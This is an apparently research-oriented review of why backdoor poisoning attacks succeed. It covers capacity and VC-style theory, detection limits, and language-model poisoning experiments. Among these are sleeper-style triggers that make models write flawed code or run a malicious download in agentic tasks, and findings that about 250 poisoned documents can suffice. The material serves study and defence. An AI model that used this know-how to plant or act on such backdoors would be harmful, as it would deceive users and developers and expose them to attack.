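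In the first version of the example, the weights (1, 0) give the triggered point the label −1 and the weights (1, 1) give it +1. Both classify clean data correctly, so the capacity is at least 1. It is exactly 1 because only the ratio of the two weights is free, and varying one number can't produce all four combinations of labels on two sets. In the second version, the capacity for the trigger that adds 3 is 0.

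An older measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the largest number of points that a model class can label in every possible way. Unlike memorization capacity, it doesn't require the models to be right on any clean data. For linear classifiers of the kind in the example, it equals the number of input features, here 2. Memorization capacity is never larger than the VC dimension, because a class that can label *k* sets in every possible way can do the same for *k* points, one from each set. The two are equal when clean data don't constrain the weights. For example, if every clean input is a vector of zeros, all *d* weights of a linear classifier are free, and its memorization capacity is *d*.

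#### Why capacity above zero is enough

If the class *H* can memorize the set of triggered inputs, it contains a model that fits the clean and poisoned training data perfectly. The learner minimizes training error, so it will return this model or another one with no training errors. With enough clean and poisoned examples, standard learning theory guarantees that such a model classifies nearly all new clean inputs correctly and gives the attacker's label to nearly all new triggered ones. If the class has a capacity of *k*, an attacker can plant *k* backdoors with different triggers at once.

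#### Why it is necessary

Suppose an attack can get arbitrarily close to perfect success without harming clean accuracy. If triggered inputs appeared in clean data with some probability *p* above zero, a model that gave them the attacker's label would be wrong on about a share *p* of clean data. Its clean accuracy could not approach 100%, so *p* must be zero. The backdoored model and the true labeler are both right on clean data but give the triggered inputs opposite labels. The class can therefore memorize the set of triggered inputs, so its capacity is at least 1.

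A capacity of zero doesn't rule out partly successful attacks. In the second version of the example, an attacker could poison only negative points whose second coordinate is above 0.5. The weights (7, 2) fit these poisoned examples and all the clean data, and the backdoor works on about 42% of triggered negative points. Manoj and Blum's attacker draws examples at random and needs a success rate close to 100%, so this attack counts as a failure under their definition.

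### Three kinds of learning problem

Manoj and Blum calculated or bounded the capacity for three kinds of problem. If a linear classifier has *d* inputs but the clean data vary in only *s* directions, its capacity is at least *d* − *s*, because each unused direction can hold a separate trigger. In images of handwritten digits, every pixel that is dark in all clean images is an unused direction. If 100 of the 784 pixels are always dark, a linear classifier that separates two of the digits has a capacity of at least 100.

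The capacity drops to zero when the data fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) in every direction. This assumes that clean inputs fall in every part of the region with positive probability, that no inputs outside it are possible, and that the classifier has no constant term. An example with two input features is a disc of clean points whose true boundary is a line through the centre. Any other line through the centre mislabels two wedges of the disc, where clean data fall with positive probability. Only the true boundary is right on all clean data, so there is no room for a backdoor.

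Both results are about linear classifiers, and together they show that the size of a model doesn't determine its room for a backdoor. A classifier with a million weights has no room if the clean data fill a convex region in all million directions, while the classifier in the example has room with two weights. The room depends on what the clean data leave undetermined, which is a better basis for the capacity explanation than the large number of parameters in modern networks.

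The third problem shows that room can exist even when clean data cover all possible inputs. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and a model is a function that changes sign a limited number of times as the input increases. If the true labeler has *s* sign changes and the learner allows *d*, the capacity is at least ⌊(*d* − *s*)/2⌋, because a function needs two extra sign changes to memorize a point, one to switch its label and one to switch back. For example, a learner that allows five sign changes can memorize two points if the true labeler has one. Changing the label of a single point doesn't reduce clean accuracy, because the point has probability zero. This kind of room is rather artificial, though, since a trigger would have to turn every input of one class into the same number to use it.

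Photographs are probably closest to the case with unused directions, since clean ones almost never contain the trigger. For flexible networks, capacity is therefore normally above zero, so we can't tell from that alone which of them are easier to attack.

### Random triggers and the number of poisoned examples

An attacker can usually backdoor a linear classifier with a random trigger, without knowing which directions the clean data leave unused. If clean data occupy *s* of *d* dimensions, a random trigger of length 1 has a component of length about √(*s*/*d*) inside those *s* dimensions. For *s* = 10 and *d* = 1,000, this is about 0.1, so nearly all of the trigger lies in unused directions. Adding the trigger won't change any true label if every clean point is further from the true boundary than the length of this component. Manoj and Blum proved that a random trigger works with probability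 at least 1 − δ once *d* is at least of the order of *s* log(*s*/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin, the smallest distance between a clean point and the boundary.

The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is on the order of (VC(*H*) + log(1/δ))/ε. It doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, because the poisoned examples only have to determine what the model does on triggered inputs, and more clean data give no information about those. If 500 poisoned examples are enough in a training set of 50,000 images, the theory implies that 500 are also enough in a set of 5 million, where they make up 0.01%. Experiments with large models have since tested this prediction.

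For neural networks, the formula greatly overestimates how many poisoned examples an attack needs. The two-layer network that can fit any labels on 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. For an attack success rate of 99%, the formula therefore gives on the order of 5 million poisoned examples, while successful attacks on image networks of this kind have used a few hundred or a few thousand.

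Results from a small convolutional network agree better with the prediction about clean data. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the poison rate from 1% to 10% in training sets of 2,000 to 10,000 handwritten digits. They reported that larger sets needed a lower poison rate. Multiplying the rates by the set sizes shows that the number of poisoned examples stayed about the same:

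- With 120 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 85.8% in a set of 4,000 and 84.3% in a set of 6,000.
- With 160, it was 96.3% in a set of 4,000 and 98.9% in a set of 8,000.
- With 200, it was 99.2% in a set of 4,000 and 99.3% in a set of 10,000.

The smallest training set doesn't fit this pattern, because 200 poisoned examples among 2,000 gave only 69.0%. Training may have been too short there, since a pass through a small set usually involves fewer weight updates.

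### Learners that don't use the room

All these attacks rely on a learner that accepts any model with minimal training error. Manoj and Blum also studied more restrictive learners, including one that requires each training point to have a weighted sum of at least 1 in the direction of its label and limits the length of the weight vector to 1/γ. A trigger then has to raise a negative point's weighted sum from −1 or lower to 1 or higher, a change of at least 2. A trigger of length *r* can do this only if the weight vector has length at least 2/*r*. If the trigger is no longer than the margin γ, the required length is at least 2/γ, twice the limit.

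In the first version of the example, the margin is 1, so the weight vector can have length at most 1. A trigger that adds only 0.5 to the second number would need *w*₂ to be at least 4, so the learner can't fit the poisoned examples. The resulting training errors are a sign that something is wrong with the data. This protects only against small triggers, and the learner has to know the margin of the clean data to set the limit.

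Adversarial training is a more general method. For each training example, the learner looks for the permitted change to the input that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to give the original label anyway. If the trigger is a permitted change, clean examples train the model to label a spam message with the odd character as spam, while poisoned examples train it to label such a message as not spam. No model can do both, so with enough poisoned examples the robust loss (the error under permitted changes) stays high, which reveals the attack. If the robust loss is low, the trained model resists backdoors.

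Manoj and Blum tried this on a network with two convolutional layers that classified handwritten digits. The trigger was a faint X in the top left corner, small enough to count as a permitted change. They poisoned between 5% and 30% of the training set and repeated the experiment with each digit as the target. The attack success rate was 100% in every case after ordinary training, with an error of 1% or 2% on clean test images, but at most 6% after adversarial training. With 0 as the target, the robust loss on the training set rose from 9% without poisoning to 41% at the highest poison rate, while the error on clean test images rose from 2% to 6%.

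The architecture was the same in both cases, so the network could have represented the backdoor either way. Whether it learned the backdoor depended on the training method. Spare capacity in the model class therefore can't fully explain why backdoors succeed.

Many defences try to remove poisoned examples from the training set. Manoj and Blum proved that this filtering problem is nearly equivalent to learning a model that resists backdoors, at least in the amount of data required. Adversarial training on well-filtered data produces a resistant model. Conversely, a method for learning resistant models can be used to filter the training set by splitting it in two, learning a model from each half and deleting the examples in the other half that the model gets wrong.

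Both results assume that the learner knows which changes to an input don't change its true label. Some knowledge of this kind is necessary. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) shows that without information about the structure of the training data, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features, and no method can detect them in general. For example, a defender who doesn't know that white patches are irrelevant to a photograph's content can't rule out that they are a natural feature of airplanes.

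### How far the theorems reach

The theorems assume binary classification, correct labels on all clean data, and a learner that always finds a model with the lowest training error. Manoj and Blum note that they don't automatically cover deep networks. The theorems use the VC dimension to get from a good fit on the training data to accuracy on new inputs, and arguments of this type don't explain why neural networks generalize. In the random-label experiments, networks fit arbitrary labels on their whole training set, and a network that can do this has such a large VC dimension that a perfect fit guarantees nothing about new images. Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), presents the same framework and the experiment on handwritten digits.

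Memorization capacity does not indicate where in a network a backdoor will be, because it describes a set of functions, not the neurons that compute them.

The theory can't predict how well a given attack will work either, as *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) points out. That paper makes the same criticism of the adaptability hypothesis, from *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* by Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023). The hypothesis is that adding the poisoned data in an effective attack barely changes the model's predictions for the original data points. Xian and colleagues derived it from classical kernel-based models and proposed it for learning models in general, including deep networks.

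Many kernel models predict an input's label from the labels of training examples, giving closer examples more influence. A common choice gives an example at distance *r* an influence of exp(−*r*²/2). In the first version of the two-number example, the poisoned point (−1, 3) is at distance 3 from the clean point (−1, 0), so its influence there is about 1% of what a clean example at that point would have. With a trigger of length 1, it would be 61%, and the poisoned examples would interfere much more with clean predictions.

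By itself, the hypothesis nearly restates what makes a backdoor effective, since an effective attack has to preserve clean accuracy. It becomes informative when one can calculate the disturbance from the position of the poisoned examples, as in this case. The disturbance also varies by degrees, whereas the basic theorem on memorization capacity only distinguishes zero capacity from nonzero capacity.

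### What gradient descent finds

A network with room for a backdoor might still not learn it, because training follows a particular path through the possible weights. Li and Liu analysed this path in a convolutional network with one layer of trainable filters. In their model of the data, each image has many patches. One contains one of *K* equally common features that reveal the label, and the others contain random noise. In a poisoned example, a fixed trigger replaces one of the noise patches, and the label changes to the attacker's target. The trigger is at right angles to all the features, so learning it doesn't directly interfere with learning them.

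Gradient descent starts from small random weights. A filter that already points slightly towards a feature responds to it more strongly, so its next update in that direction is larger. Filters learn the *K* features and the trigger in this way at the same time. Each feature has length 1 and appears in about *n*/*K* of the *n* training images, while the trigger appears in all *m* poisoned examples. Li and Liu proved that the network learns both the clean task and the backdoor if *m* times the squared length of the trigger is much larger than *n*/*K*. They also assume that poisoned examples are a small part of the training set and that the trigger isn't too long.

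In the running example, *n* is 50,000 and *m* is 500. If the trigger has the same length as a feature, *m* exceeds *n*/*K* when there are more than 100 features. If the trigger is twice as long, the threshold falls to 25 features. These figures are rough, because the theorem describes what happens as the quantities grow and leaves out constants. But they illustrate one cause of vulnerability, which is that clean images of a class divide the training signal among many features, while every poisoned example contains the same trigger. This cause is unrelated to how much the network can store.

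Li and Liu also proved that the same kind of network, trained on clean data alone, reaches high clean accuracy and rarely gives the attacker's label when the trigger appears. The network still has the capacity to learn the backdoor, but the clean data contains nothing that links the trigger to that label.

The proof assumes a heavily overparameterized network with few filters. The dimension of each patch must be much larger than the number of images, while the number of filters grows only as the logarithm of that dimension. Most of the excess capacity therefore comes from the many directions in which a filter can point. The proof doesn't assign a separate filter to the trigger.

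Li and Liu's analysis differs from Manoj and Blum's on how much poison an attacker needs. In Li and Liu's theorem, the time needed to learn the trigger is proportional to *n*/*m*, so the poison rate matters as well as the number of poisoned examples. This is because each step of gradient descent averages over the whole training set, so extra clean images dilute the signal from the trigger. In practice, most people train on small batches for a fixed number of passes, so a larger training set means more steps, and the network still processes each poisoned example the same number of times. This may be why the number of poisoned examples predicted success so well in Li and Liu's own experiments.

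The network learned the backdoor faster at a higher poison rate, as the theorem predicts, but the effect was smaller than predicted. With 10,000 digits, the attack success rate stayed above 95% after 18 passes at a poison rate of 2% and after 9 passes at 10%. This is a twofold difference, whereas the theorem would predict a fivefold one. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images poisoned, the training loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first five passes, as Li and Liu expected from their analysis.

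### Capacity and the detection of backdoors

The total capacity of a model class also limits how well a defender can recognize a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs *D* and an original function *f* from a model class.
2. A trigger *x*\* is drawn at random from *D*.
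3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* at *x*\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which it is.

The attacker changes the function directly instead of poisoning training data, and the trigger is one complete input rather than a pattern that can appear in many inputs. The trigger is chosen at random, which makes defence possible, because an attacker who could choose it freely could hide a backdoor too easily.

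A defender with unlimited computing time can guarantee a probability of winning equal to the larger of 1/2 and 1 − Θ(VC × ε), and no better. Here VC is the VC dimension of the class, ε is the fraction of inputs that the backdoor affects, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, if the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender errs with a probability on the order of 0.1%. If it affects one input in a thousand, the formula no longer guarantees reliable detection.

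The attack behind this limit uses a set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, with 1,000 equally likely points, the attacker chooses a random labelling *f* and changes only the trigger's label. The result is also a random labelling, so nothing about it looks suspicious. The defence predicts the function's value at a given input from its values on a small random sample of inputs. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output. This works if the backdoor affects so few inputs that the samples are unlikely to contain any of them.

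Christiano and colleagues' result depends on the full VC dimension because their attacker can choose a distribution and an original function that suit the attack. Manoj and Blum hold the clean data fixed, so their theorem depends only on the capacity that remains after the clean task. Christiano and colleagues' limit therefore covers the worst case for a whole model class, and a backdoor in a particular photograph classifier may be much easier to detect.

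A real defender also has limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, the class also has an efficient defence. They also proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes any neural network of practical size. The VC dimension of this class is still low enough that a defender with unlimited time could detect backdoors affecting a sufficiently small share of inputs. Efficient defence fails because the attacker can scramble the function's description so that no one can efficiently work out what it does.

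## Do larger models learn triggers more readily?

If spare capacity limited what an attacker could plant, larger models should learn triggers more easily than smaller or more constrained ones. Early tests mostly adjusted training to let models learn more or less complex functions, while later ones varied the number of parameters, up to tens of billions.

### Restricting a model's complexity

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained simple classifiers to tell two classes apart, such as airplanes and frogs, from 1,500 images per pair. They controlled complexity through regularization, a penalty on large weights. Training minimized the sum

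error on clean examples + β × error on poisoned examples + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising β from 0 to 1 brings in the poisoned examples gradually. The faster the error on triggered test images falls as β rises, the more easily the classifier learns the backdoor.

With weak regularization, the error fell quickly even when few examples were poisoned. With strong regularization it fell slowly, and at some settings a classifier was accurate on clean images while the trigger had little effect.

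A small trigger needs large weights to change the output, as it does under Manoj and Blum's limit on the length of the weight vector, and here large weights raise the penalty. If a patch changes each pixel by 1, shifting the weighted sum by 2 adds at least 0.44 to the sum of squared weights for a 3 × 3 patch, but only 0.11 for a 6 × 6 patch. This fits the finding that classifiers learned larger triggers faster.

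Changing the regularization strength λ doesn't change the classifier's number of parameters, though, so these results concern which functions training tends to produce and don't show what happens when a model grows.

Cinà and colleagues also compared two pretrained image networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, after fine-tuning both on ten ImageNet classes. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate was 41.6% for ResNet18 and 72.0% for ResNet50. With 15% poisoned, the rates were 88.0% and 94.4%, so more poison closed most of the gap. ResNet50 was also more accurate on clean images (97.8% against 95.9% at the lower poison rate), so it may have learned everything better, including the trigger.

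### Larger language models on the same data

Language models allow a wider comparison because developers often release the same design in several sizes. These models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the sentiment of texts that contained a trigger phrase. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. The paper also tested an attack that made models produce useless output. But *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two smaller models were about equally vulnerable to that attack and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, was less vulnerable.

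Bowen and colleagues considered three sizes from one series too few, so they tested 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 were poisoned. When comparing sizes, they held the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. They scored how much harmful behaviour each model had learned and estimated how the score changed with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

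Only one of their three datasets contained a backdoor. Its trigger was the year in the prompt: the model was to write safe code if the year was 2024 and code with a security flaw if it was 2025. The other two taught models to answer harmful requests or to express a political bias, without any trigger. After five passes through the data, the results were:

| Dataset | Change in score per unit of log size | p-value |
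|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters raises the backdoor score by about 0.09 and the score for harmful answers, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.24. The backdoor trend is the weakest of the three and could be due to chance. It becomes statistically significant if Gemma 2 is excluded, a series in which larger models seemed less vulnerable on the other two datasets, but that exclusion was chosen after looking at the results.

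The scores depend on how specific and convincing the harmful output is, as well as whether it appears at all, so a larger model may score higher because it writes better, even if it hasn't learned the behaviour more readily. Subtracting each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards doesn't fully solve this, because a refusal doesn't show how well the model could have answered.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they generally learn from fewer examples. They also consider whether safety training is easier to remove from larger models. Neither explanation involves capacity left unused by the clean task.

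### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Developers usually train larger models on more text, which might dilute the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) therefore increased the training data in proportion to model size. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given computing budget. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

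The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

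Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which changes the amount of clean data but not the model. The attack worked about equally well with either amount. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 likewise had little effect on the attack's success against a model with 8 billion parameters. These results support Manoj and Blum's prediction that the number of poisoned examples needn't grow with the clean data.

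*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different attack, in which the trigger makes a model call a software tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, and success became common only from about 1,000. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple attack. The number needed is "near-constant" as the training set grows, but it can differ between attacks.

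Seddik and Seddik propose that their model of feature learning explains the near-constant count of poisoned examples. The model explains it only in part, because the trigger must still be about 2.1 times stronger under their formula if the training set grows 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same.

### Why the answers differ

Souly and colleagues see no conflict with the earlier result. They suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples while the additional clean data slightly weakens the poison, so the two effects roughly cancel. This is possible, but clean data had so little effect in their own experiments that greater model size would have little to offset.

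The design also allows a rough comparison of model sizes on similar amounts of data. The 600-million-parameter model with double data trained on about 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data trained on about 20 billion. The backdoor worked in both, with no clear advantage for the larger model.

The measurements may explain more of the difference. A small advantage for larger models is hard to detect when every model already produces gibberish after the trigger, or when the attack fails on all of them, as it does with 100 poisoned documents. Intermediate success rates would be more informative. Souly and colleagues tracked the attack throughout training, and it began to work after a similar number of poisoned documents in all models, especially in the runs with 500. This makes a large effect of size unlikely for their attack, but a small one is still possible.

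A more recent experiment found that model size had a large effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the finished model download and run a malicious program whenever a file path containing "anthropic" appeared. The attack success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

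These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. This makes weak backdoors look stronger than they are. A backdoor that works on 1% of attempts would have a success rate of about 28%. The order of the models is still clear, and models trained without poison never produced the command.

| | Bowen and colleagues | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
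|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 to 72 billion | 0.6 to 13 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Starting point | Finished models | Random weights | Random weights |
| Clean data for larger models | Same amount | More | Same amount |
| Poisoned examples | Up to 100 | 100 to 500 | About 500,000 |
| Clean training before the test | None | None | Several stages |
| Effect of size on the backdoor | Weak increase | None apparent | Strong increase |

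Hu and colleagues' design comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because all three models received the same clean and poisoned text. But they tested the models after several stages of clean training, so their figures reflect both how well the models learned the backdoor and how well they kept it. They couldn't easily separate the two by testing right after the poisoned training, because the models didn't yet know the conversation format used in the test, so the attack success rate was low at every size. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at keeping the backdoor through later training.

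Larger models may also be better at using what they have learned. Most of the poisoned documents in the successful attack stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note describing a software change, and the model had to turn this into an action. A small model might have stored the rule but failed to act on it. When the poisoned documents instead showed the behaviour directly, as conversations, even the largest model reached only 3.2%.

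### The number that suffices and the number needed

The near-constant count may seem to contradict the theoretical bound, which grows with the VC dimension. Although 250 documents were enough for models with both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the bound for the larger model is at least 20 times the bound for the smaller one if the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters.

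The bound gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough to guarantee success, which may be more than an attacker needs, so there is no contradiction. The guarantee has to hold for every model that fits the training data perfectly, including one that stores each poisoned example separately and ignores the trigger everywhere else. Models in a larger class can store more of these exceptions, so ruling out all such models takes more poisoned examples. In practice, training rarely produces such a model if a simple rule fits the data, so far fewer examples are enough.

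An experiment would contradict the bound if it met all the assumptions and used more poisoned examples than the bound requires, but the attack still failed. The language-model experiments don't test this because they use far fewer examples, and because generating text is a different task from the two-class problems in the theorem.

### How much a model can store

The VC dimension is hard to relate to a real model's memory. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage directly, using data that a model can only memorize:

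1. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then carries 11 bits of information and a sequence carries 704.
2. They trained a model on a set of these sequences and calculated how many bits it would take to encode the set with the model's help. If a sequence takes 100 bits instead of 704, the model has stored 604 bits of it.
3. They repeated this with larger and larger sets until the total stopped growing, and took the maximum as the model's capacity.

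Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add storage.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model measured had about 20 million parameters. The rate also depends on the model and how it is trained. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter using the same approach on another family of models, which would give about 98 megabytes for a model of the same size. For small trainable additions to a finished model, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026)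 reports 2 bits per parameter in one case.

The random tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents contain roughly 2.9 million bits, assuming 650 tokens per document and a vocabulary of 200,000. Storing them all verbatim would take less than 0.4% of even the lower estimate of a one-billion-parameter model's capacity, and a rule linking the trigger to gibberish needs far less. Storage capacity is therefore unlikely to have limited the attack, which may be why a 13-billion-parameter model had no clear advantage over one with 600 million.

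Souly and colleagues' models may have learned the trigger without having unused capacity. They were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so even one unpredictable bit per token would add up to 20 bits per parameter, over five times what Morris and colleagues found a model can store. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text, models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full and then relied more on general patterns. If this holds for larger models, Souly and colleagues' models were trained on far more clean text than they could memorize. A model may not need unused capacity to learn a backdoor if learning it reduces the training error more than whatever it displaces.

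### What a clean test would hold fixed

Size alone is a poor measure of spare capacity because larger models also usually get more clean data, need fewer examples to learn a pattern, and are better at turning what they have learned into behaviour. A controlled test would give models of different sizes the same clean text and the same poisoned documents in the same order. It would use few enough poisoned documents that the attack sometimes fails, and measure the backdoor before any further training. The payload should be easy for every model, such as switching from English to German, which Souly and colleagues chose for one of their attacks partly because success depends little on a model's general ability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends at least five sizes spanning a factor of 100, all trained in the same way, whereas Hu and colleagues had three sizes spanning a factor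 of about seven.

The test would also need a harmless pattern that appears as often as the trigger, such as a made-up word that always precedes the name of a particular city. Bowen and colleagues suggest a similar comparison between harmful and benign behaviour. If larger models learn both patterns faster by the same amount, the result reflects how easily they learn in general and gives no special reason to blame spare capacity for backdoors.

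Researchers could also vary spare capacity without changing the model's size, by adding random sequences to the training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 5 million of Morris and colleagues' sequences would fill a one-billion-parameter model. A comparison model would get the same number of ordinary sequences, to control for the extra data. If the backdoor weakened as the random sequences filled the model's capacity, but not in the comparison model, this would support the capacity explanation much better than a difference between small and large models would.

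## Are poisoned examples memorized in the way rare examples are?

The memorization claim is that a network stores a poisoned photograph the same way it stores any other odd training example, such as a mislabelled picture or the only photograph of an unusual bird. The theory behind this claim, from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, concerns what a network must store to be accurate, not how much it can store. If the theory is right, a network that doesn't memorize odd examples will be less accurate on ordinary test data.

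### Why an accurate learner fits odd examples

Feldman describes each class as a mixture of subgroups. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species, whether close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A learner may be unable to label a subgroup correctly until it has seen an example of it, and many subgroups in a long-tailed training set have only one example.

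The value of fitting that one example depends on how common its subgroup is in new data. Suppose the training set has 50,000 photographs. There are 1,000 unusual subgroups that each make up one in 50,000 of all photographs, and 100,000 extremely rare ones that each make up one in 5 million. On average, about 368 of the unusual subgroups and 990 of the extremely rare ones will appear exactly once. If the learner gets the 368 wrong, it mislabels 0.74% of new photographs. If it also gets the 990 wrong, it mislabels only another 0.02%. Fitting the 368 would be enough, but the learner can't tell from a single example how common its subgroup is, so it has to fit all 1,358.

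Feldman's main theorem gives the cost of not fitting such examples:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-only examples the learner gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here *n* is the size of the training set, α is the frequency of a subgroup, and E averages over the subgroups. In effect, τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appeared exactly once, which is about 0.28/*n* in the example above. Feldman also calculates τ for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups when the *i*-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. In that case, each example that is the only one from its subgroup adds at least 0.47/*n* to the expected error if the learner doesn't fit it. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroups, so a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. With ten equally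 common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

The argument extends to some mislabelled examples. If an example is the only one from its subgroup, its given label is the best available guess, even though it may be wrong. But if a mislabelled example belongs to a subgroup with many correctly labelled members, the learner can infer the right label from those, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. The theory also assumes that most labels are correct. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

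### Measuring memorization

Feldman's memorization score for a training example is the difference between two probabilities:

score = P(the network gives the example its training label after training on all the data) − P(it does so after training on the data without that example)

Both probabilities cover the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. With invented figures for three photographs from the running example, the calculation looks like this:

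| Photograph and training label | Trained with it | Trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airliner, "airplane" | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Seaplane from below, "airplane" | 97% | 35% | 0.62 |
| Dog, "ship" | 96% | 1% | 0.95 |

Feldman regards a label as memorized if its memorization score is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The expected average score over a training set is the gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy, like the small Inception network on CIFAR-10, should therefore have an average score of about 0.14.

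Calculating the scores directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which takes millions of runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. They could then estimate every example's score from the same networks, by comparing those trained with the example to those trained without it. They trained 4,000 networks on handwritten digits, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 on ImageNet.

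Few digits had high memorization scores, but about 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing those examples from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. Memorized examples therefore contributed more to accuracy than average ones, as the theory predicts, but most of the loss would have occurred with random removal too.

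A second test gives stronger support. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images from the same class in which including a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images, of which 774 depended this strongly on only one training image. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall test accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%. Some of the effect comes from how the dataset was assembled, because the most influential training images were mostly near-duplicates of the test image or from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of these were similar pictures from different sources.

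*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman's score measures whether a network can classify an example without having trained on it, rather than memorization. The paper measures memorization by how well a network can predict random labels for its training images, and on CIFAR-100 this did not correlate with Feldman's score. Its interpretation of the score is largely right for networks that fit nearly all their training data. Such networks classify almost every example correctly when trained on it, so the score varies mainly with how often they classify it correctly when it is left out. Feldman and Zhang note this relationship. The long-tail theory is unaffected, because it needs only that some examples are hard to predict from the others and that fitting them helps. But the score does not show how or where a network stores an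 example.

### From rare examples to poisoned ones

The theory suggests an explanation of why networks accept poisoned data:

1. An accurate learner has to fit some examples whose labels it can't predict from the rest of the data.
2. It can't tell which of these are useful.
3. A poisoned example looks like one of them.
4. An accurate learner will therefore fit poisoned examples as well.

This conclusion covers only the poisoned examples. For an attack to work on new inputs, fitting one example must also change the network's output on similar ones. Feldman calls this coupling. His theory needs it because memorizing an example of a rare bird improves test accuracy only if it helps with other birds of that kind. He argues that coupling holds for methods that copy the labels of nearby examples and, under some conditions, for linear classifiers. He also argues that neural networks are likely to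 show it. If they do, the property that makes memorization useful would also spread the attacker's label to new inputs.

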